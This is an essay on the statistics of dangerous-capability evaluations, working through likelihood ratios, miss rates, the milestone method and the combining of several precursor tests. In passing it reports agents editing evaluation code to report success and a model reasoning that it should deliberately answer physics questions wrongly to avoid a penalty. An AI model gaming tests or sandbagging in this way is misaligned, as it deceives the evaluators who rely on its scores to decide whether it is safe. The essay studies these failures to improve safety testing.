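That judgement often comes from experts, whose record is mixed. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters when AI would reach various milestones. One milestone was matching the best of five teams of virologists on a written test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments, which most participants expected to happen after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025.

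Forecasters overestimated how well novices with access to AI models would do in the laboratory trial with 153 participants. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict what share of these novices would complete the trial's three core tasks. The median forecast was 27%, but 5.2% completed them. Virologists did worst, with a median of 40%, while forecasters chosen for their past accuracy had a median of 16%. Experts had expected too little of a model on a written test and too much of novices using models in the laboratory, so there is no simple correction for their forecasts. Developers should at least collect the forecasts before the experts learn the test result, because otherwise the prior will already include it.

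When the prior is this uncertain, Fairfield and Charman suggest repeating the calculation with several priors, or reporting the likelihood ratio and letting readers supply their own. They also accept equal probabilities for all hypotheses as a default, but this works badly here because the answer depends on how someone divides the possibilities. The probability of capability is 50% if the hypotheses are "able" and "unable", but 67% if "able" is split into "able alone" and "able with expert help". Using several priors is more informative. With *m* = 0.05 and *c* = 0.9, priors of 5%, 20% and 60% give posteriors of 0.3%, 1.4% and 7.7%. If all of these are below the developer's limit, the choice of prior doesn't matter much.

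### Easier and harder tests

Making a precursor test easier lowers both *m* and *c*, because able and unable systems alike fail less often. Whether a failure becomes stronger evidence depends on which rate falls faster. Here are two tests given to the same 200 able and 800 unable systems:

| | Easier test (*m* = 0.02, *c* = 0.4) | Harder test (*m* = 0.2, *c* = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| Able systems that fail | 4 of 200 | 40 of 200 |
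| Unable systems that fail | 320 of 800 | 760 of 800 |
| Likelihood ratio for a failure | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Probability of capability after a failure | 1.2% | 5.0% |
| Probability of capability after a pass | 29% | 80% |

A failure on the easier test is about four times as strong as a failure on the harder test as evidence of inability, even though the harder test correctly fails nearly all the unable systems. If a developer cleared every system that failed, it would clear 40 dangerous systems using the harder test and 4 using the easier one.

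The drawback of the easier test is that 480 harmless systems pass it and need further assessment, compared with 40 for the harder test. A developer in a hurry to release a model therefore has a reason to prefer the harder test.

Making a test easier helps only up to a point. Some able systems don't use the skill, for example because an accomplice supplies it, and their models may fail however simple the exercises are. As the test gets easier, *m* levels off while *c* keeps falling. If *m* stays at 0.02 and *c* drops to 0.05, the likelihood ratio is 0.4, and a failure is only weak evidence of inability. The best test for showing inability is one that almost every able system passes and a good share of unable systems fail.

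### Near misses

So far, a failure has meant any score below the pass mark, whether the model solved nothing or fell one exercise short. A near miss is more typical of models that can do harm than a score of zero is, so it should lower the estimate less, and in some cases it should raise the estimate.

*The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation* (Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh, 2019) illustrates this with a blood sugar test for diabetes in a hypothetical population. A reading of 98 mg/dL or more counts as positive. 40% of people with diabetes and 95% of healthy people fall below that, so a negative result has a likelihood ratio of 0.42 and lowers a 10% probability of diabetes to about 5%. But readings between 93 and 98 occur in 21% of people with diabetes and 18% of healthy people. The ratio for that range is 1.17, so a reading of 95 counts as negative but slightly raises the probability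 of diabetes. Nearly all the reassurance from a negative result comes from readings below 93, which have a ratio of about 0.25.

A score-specific likelihood ratio applies the same idea to a precursor test. It is the probability that an able system gets a particular score, divided by the probability that an unable system gets it. The figures below are invented, but they divide up the harder test above, with *m* = 0.2 and *c* = 0.95, and use a prior of 20%:

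| Score out of 20 (pass mark 16) | Able systems | Unable systems | Likelihood ratio | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 60% | 0.017 | 0.4% |
| 1 to 11 | 4% | 25% | 0.16 | 3.8% |
| 12 to 15 | 15% | 10% | 1.5 | 27% |
| 16 or more | 80% | 5% | 16 | 80% |

A developer who reports only that the model failed gets an estimate of 5% in each of the first three rows, which is too high for a model that scored zero and far too low for one that scored 15. A score of zero can cut the odds by more than the fivefold limit for failures as a whole, because only 1% of able systems score zero. The 1/*m* limit still applies, but *m* is 0.01 instead of 0.2, so a zero can cut the odds by up to a factor of 100.

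This assumes that a score of zero reflects a lack of skill. A capable model will also score zero if the software around it crashes or if it refuses every exercise. A zero with no partial progress may therefore deserve more suspicion than a score of three. Testers should read what the model did before lowering their estimate by the full amount.

The other difficulty is the amount of data needed. Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh note that estimating the ratio for an exact score usually takes a very large database, so analysts group scores into ranges. *Calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification* describes this for software that predicts whether genetic variants cause disease. The researchers checked on fresh variants whether each range of scores reached the required likelihood ratio, from about 2.4 for the weakest grade of evidence to 1,124 for the strongest.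 They could do this because they had variants already classified as harmful or benign, but AI developers have no comparable collection of systems, so their ranges will involve much judgement. They should at least fix the ranges before seeing the score, so that they can't draw a boundary just above their own model's result.

### Hoop tests in political science

Political scientists have a verbal version of this reasoning. In process tracing, a researcher tries to explain a single historical event by looking for evidence that should exist if a given explanation is true. Stephen Van Evera named several kinds of test for such evidence in 1997, including the hoop test. *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences* (Mahoney, 2012) describes this test as a hoop that a hypothesis must jump through to remain under consideration. Passing the test does not confirm the hypothesis.

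Mahoney's example comes from Theda Skocpol's work on revolutions. Skocpol reasoned that peasants need some land and some freedom from landlords and officials to form strong communities. In nineteenth-century Prussia east of the Elbe, peasants had tiny plots at most and lived under close supervision, so the hypothesis that they had strong communities failed. French peasants in the eighteenth century had both land and autonomy, so the same hypothesis about them survived, although they might still not have formed strong communities.

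A precursor test is a hoop test for the hypothesis that a system can do the threat task. Passing is usually weak evidence for that hypothesis because many systems that can't do the task also pass. A pass multiplies the odds by (1 − *m*)/(1 − *c*), which is only 1.6 for the easier test above but 16 for the harder one. Mahoney recognises that passing a harder test is stronger evidence. For example, the Indian state of Kerala had unusually high female literacy and life expectancy for a poor region, so passing a test that required both was good evidence that women there had high status.

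Mahoney holds that failing a hoop test eliminates the hypothesis, whether the hoop was easy or hard. This is true only if *m* is zero. In *Mixing Methods*, Humphreys and Jacobs (2015) developed a Bayesian version of process tracing that treats the strength of each clue as a matter of degree and allows for uncertainty about it. They point out in their *Supplementary Materials* that the traditional hoop test assumes a probability of exactly 1 that the evidence will appear if the hypothesis is true. They also show that failing even a strong hoop test should barely lower the probability of a hypothesis that was almost certain beforehand, because most failures will then occur in cases where the hypothesis is true.

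Bennett once called passing a hoop test necessary for a hypothesis to survive, but has since withdrawn the word "necessary" as misleading. One of his reasons is that a true hypothesis can fail the test because of a mistaken assumption about how to measure the evidence. A precursor test with a broken measurement link has the same problem.

Mahoney does allow for doubt by reclassifying a hoop test as a "straw in the wind" if the generalisation behind it is only probable. A straw in the wind is evidence that points one way without settling the matter. But this category is very broad. With *c* = 0.9, it includes a failure that divides the odds by 18 (*m* = 0.05) and one that divides them by 4.5 (*m* = 0.2), and a developer may well want to release a model after the first but not the second.

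Fairfield and Charman would drop the named tests because evidence differs only in strength. They suggest measuring that strength in decibels, by taking ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. They regard about 30 decibels, roughly the difference in loudness between a quiet bedroom and a conversation, as decisive. A failure with *m* = 0.05 and *c* = 0.9 provides about 13 decibels of evidence against capability. Reaching 30 would require a miss rate of one in a thousand or lower.

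They also warn that putting numbers on this kind of evidence is fairly arbitrary. An *m* of 0.05 is no better founded than "few able systems fail", but using numbers lets people see where they disagree. If two reviewers both start from 20% and accept a *c* of 0.9, but one ends at 1.4% and the other at 5.3%, they must disagree about how often able systems fail the test, and they can look for evidence on that.

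## Estimating how often capable systems fail the precursor test

A system that can do the threat task may fail the precursor test because its model lacks the skill and the system manages without it, or because its model has the skill and the test misjudges it. The miss rate includes both kinds of failure:

*m* = *a* · *s* + (1 − *a*) · *f*

Here *a* is the share of able systems whose models lack the skill, *s* is the probability that an able system without the skill fails the test, and *f* is the probability that an able system with the skill fails it. Suppose *a* is 0.05, *s* is 0.95 and *f* is 0.10. Out of 1,000 able systems, 50 lack the skill and about 48 of those fail, along with 95 of the other 950, so the overall failure rate *m* is about 0.14. About twice as many failures come from models that have the skill as from models that lack it, which are the exceptions to the necessity claim.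 If the skill were strictly necessary, *a* would be zero and *m* would still be 0.10.

The table shows what this does to a prior of 20%, with *s* at 0.95 and the baseline failure rate *c* at 0.9.

| *a* | *f* | *m* | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.7% |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 3.8% |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 1.8% |
| 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 6.6% |

Improving the test is worthwhile when few capable systems lack the skill, because cutting *f* from 0.10 to 0.02 then halves the posterior. If a quarter of them lack it, the posterior stays above 6% even with a test that never fails a model that has the skill, so the developer needs to test for a different precursor skill.

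The value of *s* is usually close to 1, but it falls if models can pass without the skill. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists cases in which agents found the answers to hacking exercises in online blogs or changed the evaluation code to report success. A lower *s* reduces *m*. But systems that can't do the threat task can use the same loopholes, so *c* falls too, and a failure may be no more informative than before.

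Ideally, a developer would give the precursor test to a large collection of systems known to be able to do the threat task, and *m* would be the share that failed, for whatever reason. Developers almost never have such a collection, so they have to use less direct evidence.

### Systems that completed the task or a realistic simulation

If some systems have completed a realistic simulation of the threat task, such as an attack on a practice network, a developer can give them the precursor test and count the failures. The main bias is that the first systems to complete a simulation are often well above the minimum ability required, and strong models tend to do well on precursor tests too. Systems that can only just do the threat task probably fail the precursor test more often, and they most resemble a model whose ability is in doubt.

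An easier approach is to read the records of successful runs and look for any in which the system never used the skill. Such a run shows that the task can be done without the skill, but the system may still have it. A cook who makes a good pie with shop-bought pastry may also make excellent pastry. Counting these runs can therefore overstate *a*. It can also understate *a*, because a cook who is good at pastry will usually make some even when shop-bought pastry would do. To find out whether the system lacks the skill, testers have to give that same system the precursor test, with thorough elicitation.

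Some grading methods also hide exceptions. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025), which evaluates AI agents on financial office work, describes a rule that gives agents credit for earlier checkpoints when the final result is correct. An agent that produces the right spreadsheet gets the point for reading the input files even if the record doesn't show that it read them. This is a fair way to mark the work, but it hides skipped steps. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) scores agents on hacking challenges using checkpoints from published solutions. Each challenge has only one solution path, so the choice of challenges already rules out most exceptions.

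### The milestone method

The best available measurement of skipped steps comes from a check on the milestone method. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced this method in 2024 for tasks that models almost never complete. Testers divide the task into milestones, start the agent at each one as if it had completed the earlier ones, and measure how often it reaches the next. They multiply these success rates to estimate the rate for the whole task. If an agent passes each of three milestones one time in ten, the estimate is one in 1,000. A few dozen runs per milestone give a rough figure, whereas testers would need about 1,000 runs of the whole task to expect one success.

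The multiplication is valid only if the agent has to complete every milestone in the given order, so the method assumes that every milestone is strictly necessary.

*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) tested that assumption on ten harmless tasks, six with GPT-4o and four with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. In one task, the agent works out how long the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would take to run to the Moon. In another, it follows a trail of puzzles through a series of folders. Each task had two to eight milestones, and the researchers chose tasks in which each step depended on the last, which should favour the method. They ran each task 100 times from start to finish and each milestone 100 times, starting the later milestones from randomly chosen runs that had passed the previous one.

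They then graded the complete runs in two ways. Strict grading required the agent to submit the correct value for every milestone, in order, as well as the correct final answer. The other method counted only the final answer. With strict grading, the true solve rate fell outside the milestone estimate's 97.5% confidence interval for only one of the ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, it fell outside for seven, and was above the upper limit in all of them.

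| Task | Milestone estimate (upper limit) | Runs with every milestone right | Runs with final answer right | Share of right answers that missed a milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a program twice | 0.1% (0.3%) | 1 | 3 | 67% |
| Debug a program | 36% (45%) | 30 | 40 | 25% |
| Run to the Moon | 18% (23%) | 20 | 25 | 20% |
| Collatz sequence | 67% (75%) | 72 | 76 | 5% |
| Secret Santa puzzle | 32% (40%) | 38 | 48 | 21% |
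| Scavenger hunt | 39% (48%) | 46 | 79 | 42% |
| Food sales | 77% (84%) | 73 | 95 | 23% |
| Fibonacci number | 25% (33%) | 27 | 29 | 7% |
| Freon volumes | 56% (65%) | 58 | 91 | 36% |
| Repeated doubling | 95% (97%) | 96 | 96 | 0% |

The last column is calculated from the two before it. Both rules apply to the same runs, and every run that satisfies the strict rule also has the right final answer, so subtracting the strict count from the other gives the number of successes that missed a milestone. Across all ten tasks, 121 of the 582 runs that reached the right answer, or about 21%, missed at least one milestone. The share varies too much between tasks for the average to be a reliable estimate for a new task.

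This 21% isn't an estimate of *a*. An agent that missed a milestone may have guessed, worked in a different order, or done the step correctly without submitting the value. In all ten tasks, the same model also completed at least one run with every milestone right, so it had each skill at least some of the time, and by that standard none of the ten is a system that lacks the skill. The program-editing task is a borderline case, with one such run in 100. The figure does show that steps that look unavoidable to a task's designer often aren't, even in tasks chosen for their fixed sequence. Højmark and colleagues expect the problem to be worse in complex real-world tasks, which usually have more routes to a solution.

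They also tested a second method from Phuong and colleagues, for milestones that a model can't pass alone. An expert goes through the model's suggested next steps, starting with the most probable, and picks the first one that makes progress. Picking suggestion number *i* multiplies the estimated chance of success by 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)). Picking even the top suggestion halves the estimate, so a model that needs no help over ten steps gets an estimate below 0.1%. For the freon task, this method estimated a success rate of 0.2%, when the true rate was 91%.

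These were early results on models that are now old, but evaluators still use milestones. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends them to capture gradual improvement. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues work out what can be concluded when an agent fails every run at every milestone. Their example is a four-milestone task from Phuong and colleagues, in which two Gemini 1.0 models each failed all ten unguided runs at each milestone. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, a model's record supports 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the task within 185 attempts at individual milestones is at most 1%. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same 1% limit holds for only 10 attempts.

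Both figures assume that the agent can't skip a milestone or find another route. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues say that the testing doesn't check whether success rates from prepared starting points carry over to actual use, and they cite the underestimates that Højmark and colleagues found as a reason for doubt. Their calculation makes the milestone method more rigorous about repeated attempts, but it adds no evidence on how often agents succeed without completing a milestone.

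### Harmless tasks with the same structure

A developer who can't run the threat task can look for a harmless task that depends on a simpler skill in a similar way, and count how often models that can do the harmless task fail a test of the simpler skill. *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports such counts for 732 pairs of questions in mathematics, coding and instruction following. In every pair, the harder question requires all the steps or knowledge needed for the easier one, and more. For example, one easier question asks how many bedrooms there are in two houses with three bedrooms each. The harder one adds that each bedroom has two windows and asks for the number of windows.

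For each of 19 models, the researchers estimated the probability of answering the easier question correctly given a correct answer to the harder one. Subtracting this from 1 gives the miss rate of a one-question precursor test. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest average miss rate, at about 8% overall and 12% on coding. The weakest model averaged 49%. These failures count towards *f* because the easier question is necessary by design. The researchers found that the causes included misreading the question and being distracted by irrelevant details.

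The coding figures also show that a single failure can be weak evidence even when the easier skill is strictly necessary. GPT-4 Turbo answered 80.8% of the harder coding questions and 85.5% of the easier ones correctly. Together with the 12% miss rate, these rates imply that the model failed the easier question about 25% of the time when it failed the harder one. The likelihood ratio (0.12/0.25) is therefore just under 0.5, so failing the easier question only roughly halves the odds that the model can answer the harder one.

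A test with many questions would miss fewer capable models than a single question would, because careless slips tend to average out. More capable models were also usually more consistent, so today's models may have lower miss rates than GPT-4 Turbo. But their abilities are still uneven. The UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

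The pairs provide little information about *a*, because a model answering a short question can't use an accomplice, a search engine or an alternative method. A harmless task is a good substitute only if it allows the same workarounds as the threat task. If the attacker would have a browser and three months, the model doing the harmless task needs comparable tools and time.

A model may also be able to do the harder task because it has learned only the part of the simpler skill that the task needs. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) trained small neural networks on a task that uses only the first of the five sums that make up a simpler task. A linear probe, a simple statistical tool for reading information from a network's internal activity, recovered the first sum 97% to 98% of the time and the others only 5% to 10%. These networks would fail a precursor test covering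 all five sums, although they had learned to do the harder task with low average error. Small networks trained on one artificial task may not behave like large language models, but the result is a good reason to test only the part of a skill that the threat task uses.

### Practitioners, past incidents and expert judgment

Human practitioners can do many threat tasks, or close simulations of them, and are easier to find than capable AI systems. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (2025) describes a study of cognitive bias in which participants attacked a simulated mid-sized organisation over many hours. They chose their own methods, and the researchers recorded their actions and notes. In some experiments, the researchers also collected hourly reports of the techniques participants had used. A developer could give the precursor test to participants in a study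 like this and count how many of those who succeeded in the attack had failed the test.

Yang and colleagues suggest that a person who can solve the harder question in a pair should always solve the easier one, apart from careless mistakes, whereas even the best models sometimes couldn't. Counting the skilled practitioners who fail a basic test therefore probably understates how often an able AI system fails it. The understatement is worse if the study only accepts people with professional qualifications, since the skilled people who fail the test may well be amateurs.

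Past incidents show what attackers did under real conditions. The natural measure is the share of successful attacks in which the attackers didn't use the skill. Like the record of a single run, this counts methods rather than abilities, because an attacker who bought a password may also be able to find software flaws. Investigators see only the attacks that someone discovered and reported, so quiet attacks by skilled people are probably underrepresented. A famous case may also appear in many reports and be counted more than once. Most importantly, a model that does the rest of the work very well may not need a skill that every past attacker had.

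Expert judgment is the least direct evidence, but for some threat tasks it's the only kind available. Asking for *a*, *s* and *f* separately helps, since a biologist may know a lot about how people work around a missing laboratory skill and nothing about how often evaluation software crashes. A concrete question also works better than an abstract one: "Out of 100 systems that could do this, how many would contain a model that fails this test?" Experts should describe possible exceptions before giving a number, because someone who can't think of any will tend to answer zero.

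The experts who estimate this rate are often the ones who chose the precursor skill, which gives them a reason to think it matters. They can also be wrong in either direction, as the earlier forecasts about virology tests and laboratory novices showed. A partial check is to ask them about harmless tasks where the answer is known, such as how often GPT-4 Turbo fails the easier coding question after solving the harder one. An expert who says 1%, which is too low, should probably raise their estimate for the threat task as well.

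### Failures by models that have the skill

Evidence on *f* is much better than evidence on *a*, because testers can look for these faults without access to a system that can do harm. They can read the logs of failed runs, repair the test and run it again.

Kirgis and colleagues did this for τ-Bench Airline, which tests whether AI agents can handle customer requests to an airline while following company policy. They looked for tasks that almost no agent completed, and for tasks on which the more capable agents failed relatively more often, which should seldom happen on a sound test. They then checked the suspicious tasks by hand and found that half of the benchmark's 50 tasks were faulty. In nine, the official answer conflicted with the policy the agent had to follow. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

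The score was the share of tasks that an agent completed on all five attempts. Across 13 models, the average was 20.8% on the full set and 40.0% without the faulty tasks. Agents must therefore have averaged under 2% on the faulty half. If this had been a precursor test with a pass mark of 60%, even a perfect agent would almost certainly have failed, and *f* would have been close to 1.

Smaller faults matter mainly for models near the pass mark. The same paper lists a scoring bug that understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16% on HCAST, a set of software tasks, and an overly strict marking rule that understated Claude Opus 4.5's performance by 17% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. If the pass mark were 16 out of 20, a fault that size could easily explain why a model failed with a score of 15, but not with a score of 2.

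Other failures come from the tools around the model. Errors in using tools accounted for more than half of the failed tasks in some of the evaluations that Kirgis and colleagues reviewed, and adding a missing tool often improved performance by over 10%. Graders also score refusals as failures, including when a model stops working without saying why. In one case, OpenAI's o3 model wrote in its reasoning that it should deliberately get physics questions wrong because a high score would be penalised.

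For the newest models, the limit on computing power may be the most common reason why capable systems fail the test. AISI varied the number of tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes) that agents could use on its hacking tasks. Agents solved around 8% of the tasks only when they could use 10 million tokens or more, and some tasks needed up to 50 million. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, leading models could complete tasks that would take a skilled person roughly two hours, with an 80% success rate. Raising the limit to 50 million increased that length to roughly 14 hours.

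Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI also finds that newer models gain more from a larger budget than older ones, so *f* may rise from one model to the next even if the developer keeps the test and its token limit the same. On a set of health questions, though, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. A sensible rule is to raise the limit until the score stops rising, or at least until it matches the number of tokens the attacker in the threat task could afford.

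The probability that a model with the skill scores below the pass mark is *f*, and none of these figures measures it directly. The 16% figure, for example, is how much too low an average score was. To estimate *f*, a developer can take models known from other evidence to have the skill, give them the test exactly as the new model will take it, and count how many fail. Such models are fairly easy to find, unlike systems able to do the harm.

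### When no able system has failed

The miss rate *m* may be above zero even if several able systems all pass the precursor test. If the true rate were 20%, ten able systems would all pass about 11% of the time (0.8^10).

The usual approach is to find the largest miss rate that remains reasonably compatible with the result. If *n* systems all pass, the upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of *m* for which this would happen only 5% of the time:

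(1 − *m*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For larger *n* this is close to 3/*n*. The last column below applies the limit to a prior of 20% with *c* at 0.9.

| Able systems tested, none failing | Upper limit on *m* | Posterior at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 6.7% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 2.6% |
| 59 | 5% | 1.4% |
| 299 | 1% | 0.3% |

At this level of confidence, the miss rate of 0.05 used in the earlier worked examples would therefore require testing 59 able systems with no failures. The 0.4% miss rate needed to lower a 20% prior to 0.1% would require around 750 with no failures. If one of 30 able systems fails, the upper limit on the miss rate is about 15%, compared with 9.5% if none fail.

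The upper limit is deliberately cautious, so it is higher than a best guess. Someone who considered every value of *m* equally likely before testing would expect a miss rate of 1/12, or about 8%, after ten passes and no failures. A developer can reasonably use a figure like this as the central estimate and the upper limit as a pessimistic case.

The calculation assumes that the systems are independent of one another and representative of the able systems of interest, and either assumption can be false. Ten versions of one model, or ten agents built on it, will tend to pass or fail together, so they may provide little more evidence than one. We can learn a lot about a single system from fifty-nine successful runs, but hardly anything about how other able systems would do. If all the able systems in the sample are strong models from large companies, the limit doesn't apply to a weaker model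 working with a skilled accomplice, however many systems the developer has tested.

### Consistency of necessity

Social scientists have long allowed necessary conditions a few exceptions. In qualitative comparative analysis, a method for comparing cases by the conditions they share, the consistency of necessity is the fraction of cases with the outcome that also have the condition. If the outcome is being able to do the threat task and the condition is passing the precursor test, consistency is 1 − *m*. *Analysis of necessity*, a textbook chapter on the method, argues that one exception among about 100 cases shouldn't overturn a claim of necessity. Calling a skill near-necessary follows the same idea.

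The chapter uses data on 18 countries between the world wars. Democracy survived in eight of them, and all eight had high economic development and high literacy, so each condition has a consistency of 1. Of the ten countries where democracy didn't survive, two were highly developed and five were highly literate. In the terms used for precursor tests, *m* is zero for both conditions, but *c* is 0.8 for development and 0.5 for literacy.

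With eight successes, the 95% limit on *m* is 31%. At that limit, a lack of development would divide the odds of survival by about 2.6, and a lack of literacy would divide them by only 1.6. The two conditions therefore provide different amounts of evidence despite having the same perfect score, and neither provides much.

A condition can also score well because nearly every case meets it. Air is necessary for fire, but it is also present almost everywhere on Earth where nothing is burning. De Souter and Baumgartner give another example in *New sufficiency and necessity measures for model building with Coincidence Analysis*. Most people say they are competent at their jobs, and most English surnames have fewer than ten letters. Nearly everyone who reports being competent therefore has a short surname, which makes a short surname look almost necessary for competence.

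They show that when a condition is unrelated to the outcome, its consistency as a necessary condition equals the share of all cases that meet it. If 95% of AI systems pass a precursor test regardless of whether they can do the threat task, consistency is 0.95 and *m* is 0.05, which looks impressive. But *c* is also 0.05, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and a failure should not change the estimate that a system can do the task.

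De Souter and Baumgartner correct for this by multiplying the number of exceptions by the ratio of cases that meet the condition to cases that don't, so exceptions count more when most cases meet it. If 10 of 200 able systems and 40 of 800 unable ones fail, then 950 systems pass and 50 fail. Each exception then counts 19 times, and the score drops from 0.95 to 190/(190 + 190), or 0.5, the value for an unrelated condition. If 720 of the unable systems fail instead, as in the first worked example, the score rises from 0.95 to 0.98. The likelihood ratio already makes this distinction because it includes *c*, so a developer who reports both rates doesn't need a separate correction.

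### Skills that come in degrees

Most skills aren't simply present or absent, and the harm a system can do also varies. Necessary condition analysis therefore plots the level of the outcome against the level of the skill for many cases. If a high level of the skill is necessary for a high outcome, the top left corner of the plot, where cases with low skill and a high outcome would appear, is empty. Analysts draw a line along the edge of the empty area and measure the area's size relative to the whole plot. They then shuffle the data to see how often chance alone would leave an empty area as large.

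Researchers can turn the line into a table of minimum requirements. *Data analysis*, a chapter from a guide to the method, gives one for 108 salespeople. Neither ambition nor sociability was necessary for sales performance up to 40% of the observed range. Reaching 70% required at least 29% of the range for ambition and 23% for sociability, and reaching the top required at least 67% for ambition and 98% for sociability. Unlike a single pass mark, a similar table for a precursor skill could show that a model needs little of the skill to help with a minor attack and much more to help with a major one.

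The method is less useful for estimating rare exceptions. A few extreme cases determine where the line goes, so one new system with low skill and high capability could move it a long way. The shuffling test only checks whether the skill and the outcome are unrelated, and it can give a statistically significant result with as few as four cases. Even if all four were capable systems that passed the precursor test, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate would be 53%.

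## Combining results from several precursor tests

Developers usually run more than one precursor test. Suppose the prior probability that a model can do the threat task is 20%, and the model fails three tests, each with a miss rate *m* of 0.1 and a baseline failure rate *c* of 0.9. If the developer simply multiplies the likelihood ratios, each failure divides the odds by nine. Three failures divide them by 729, and the probability falls to about 0.03%.

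This assumes that able systems that fail one test are no more likely than other able systems to fail the next. Suppose instead that 3% of able systems share a feature that makes them fail all three tests, while each test on its own still misses 10% of able systems. The table covers 5,000 systems, 1,000 of them able.

| Systems that fail | Able, if independent | Able, with the shared cause | Unable |
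|---|---|---|---|
| The first test | 100 | 100 | 3,600 |
| The first two | 10 | 35 | 3,240 |
| All three | 1 | 30 | 2,916 |

If failures are independent, one in 2,917 of the systems that fail all three tests is able. With the shared cause, the figure is 30 in 2,946, or about 1%, which is roughly thirty times higher. The third test then adds almost no information, because 30 of the 35 able systems that failed the first two tests (86%) also fail the third, close to the 90% rate for unable systems.

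Separate data on each test can't distinguish the two cases, because every test has the same *m* and *c* in both. To tell them apart, the developer has to know how often an able system fails several of the tests.

### What independence requires

The general rule for three failures is:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(fails all three | able) / P(fails all three | unable)

Multiplying the separate likelihood ratios gives the same answer if the results are independent among able systems and also independent among unable ones. Even then, the results will normally be correlated across all systems together. In the independent version of the example, 74% of the 5,000 systems fail any given test, but 88% of those that fail the first also fail the second, because most of them are unable. Multiplying is still valid with this kind of correlation, but it can give the wrong answer if results are correlated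 within the able group or within the unable group.

Some correlation of that kind is likely even if the tests have no faults. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, explain that two pieces of evidence about safety-critical software can be independent if we know the program's exact failure rate, yet dependent if we know only that the rate is above one in a thousand. "Able" and "unable" are similarly broad categories. Suppose half the able systems are strong and fail each test 2% of the time, while the other half are barely able and fail each test 18% of the time. The average is still 10%, but 0.29% of able systems fail all three tests instead of 0.1%. If the unable systems are also mixed, with half failing every test and half failing each one 80% of the time, the posterior is about 0.1%, three times the figure for independent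 tests.

Dependence between test results matters less among unable systems, because so many of them fail each test. With *c* at 0.9, between 70% and 90% of them fail all three tests, however dependent the results are. The share of able systems that fail all three could be anywhere from zero to 10%.

### Why able systems fail together

A single alternative method can make several skills unnecessary. An intruder with a bought password needs neither to find a software flaw nor to exploit one, so the attack could succeed even if the intruder's model fails tests of both skills. An expert accomplice could supply every laboratory skill that a developer tested. Weak elicitation can also make several results misleading at once when all the tests use the same set-up. If the token limit is too low or the model refuses anything that looks dangerous, it will probably fail every test.

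Software engineers met this problem when they tried to make critical systems more reliable by running two separately written programs, so that the system fails only if both programs fail on the same input. *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2012) reviews the experiments, in which separately written programs tended to fail together more often than independence would predict. Eckhardt and Lee had proposed in 1985 that this happens because some inputs are harder than others. When one program fails, the input was probably a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail too. Similarly, a model that can do harm but fails one precursor test is more likely than most such models to have abilities that are hard to bring out, or to manage without the usual skills, so it is more likely to fail the other tests too.

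The second program still helped on average, though less than it would have if the two programs had failed independently. Littlewood and Miller showed in theory that programs written by deliberately different methods could do even better than independent ones, because inputs that are hard for one may be easy for the other. Littlewood and Povyakalo doubt that anyone could be certain a particular pair had achieved this. Even so, the idea is useful for choosing precursor tests. A written exam, a practical exercise and a trial with human helpers have fewer weaknesses in common than three sets of exercises run through the same agent software.

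Even a rare shared cause of misses can matter. When engineers assess hardware, they often assume that a fixed share of each component's failures also affects the other components. Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, give typical values of 1% to 30%. The three-test example uses the top of that range, with the shared cause accounting for 30% of each test's misses. At 1%, the shared cause would affect only one able system in 1,000, but the posterior would still be 0.07%, double what it would be with no shared cause. Those values are for hardware, and precursor tests that all use one set-up could easily share more of their misses.

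### Mixed results

Suppose a model fails one test and passes another, where both have *m* = 0.05 and *c* = 0.9 and the results are independent among able systems and among unable ones. Of 10,000 systems, 2,000 are able. This combination occurs in 95 of the able systems (2,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) and 720 of the unable ones (8,000 × 0.9 × 0.1), so the posterior is 95/815, or about 12%. The failure divides the odds by 18 and the pass multiplies them by 9.5, so together they only roughly halve the odds.

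Under one reading of the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues, failing either test is enough to clear a system. This rule would treat this 12% as zero, and across all 10,000 systems it would clear 195 that can do harm. Clearing only systems that fail both tests would reduce that number to 5, but 1,440 more harmless systems would need further assessment.

A developer who ignores a shared cause of failure will be too worried by a mixed result and far too reassured by two failures. If 3% of able systems fail both tests because of a shared cause and each *m* is still 0.05, only 39 able systems have a mixed result, because a pass on either test rules out that cause. The posterior after a mixed result is then about 5% instead of 12%. After two failures, it is 0.9% instead of 0.08%.

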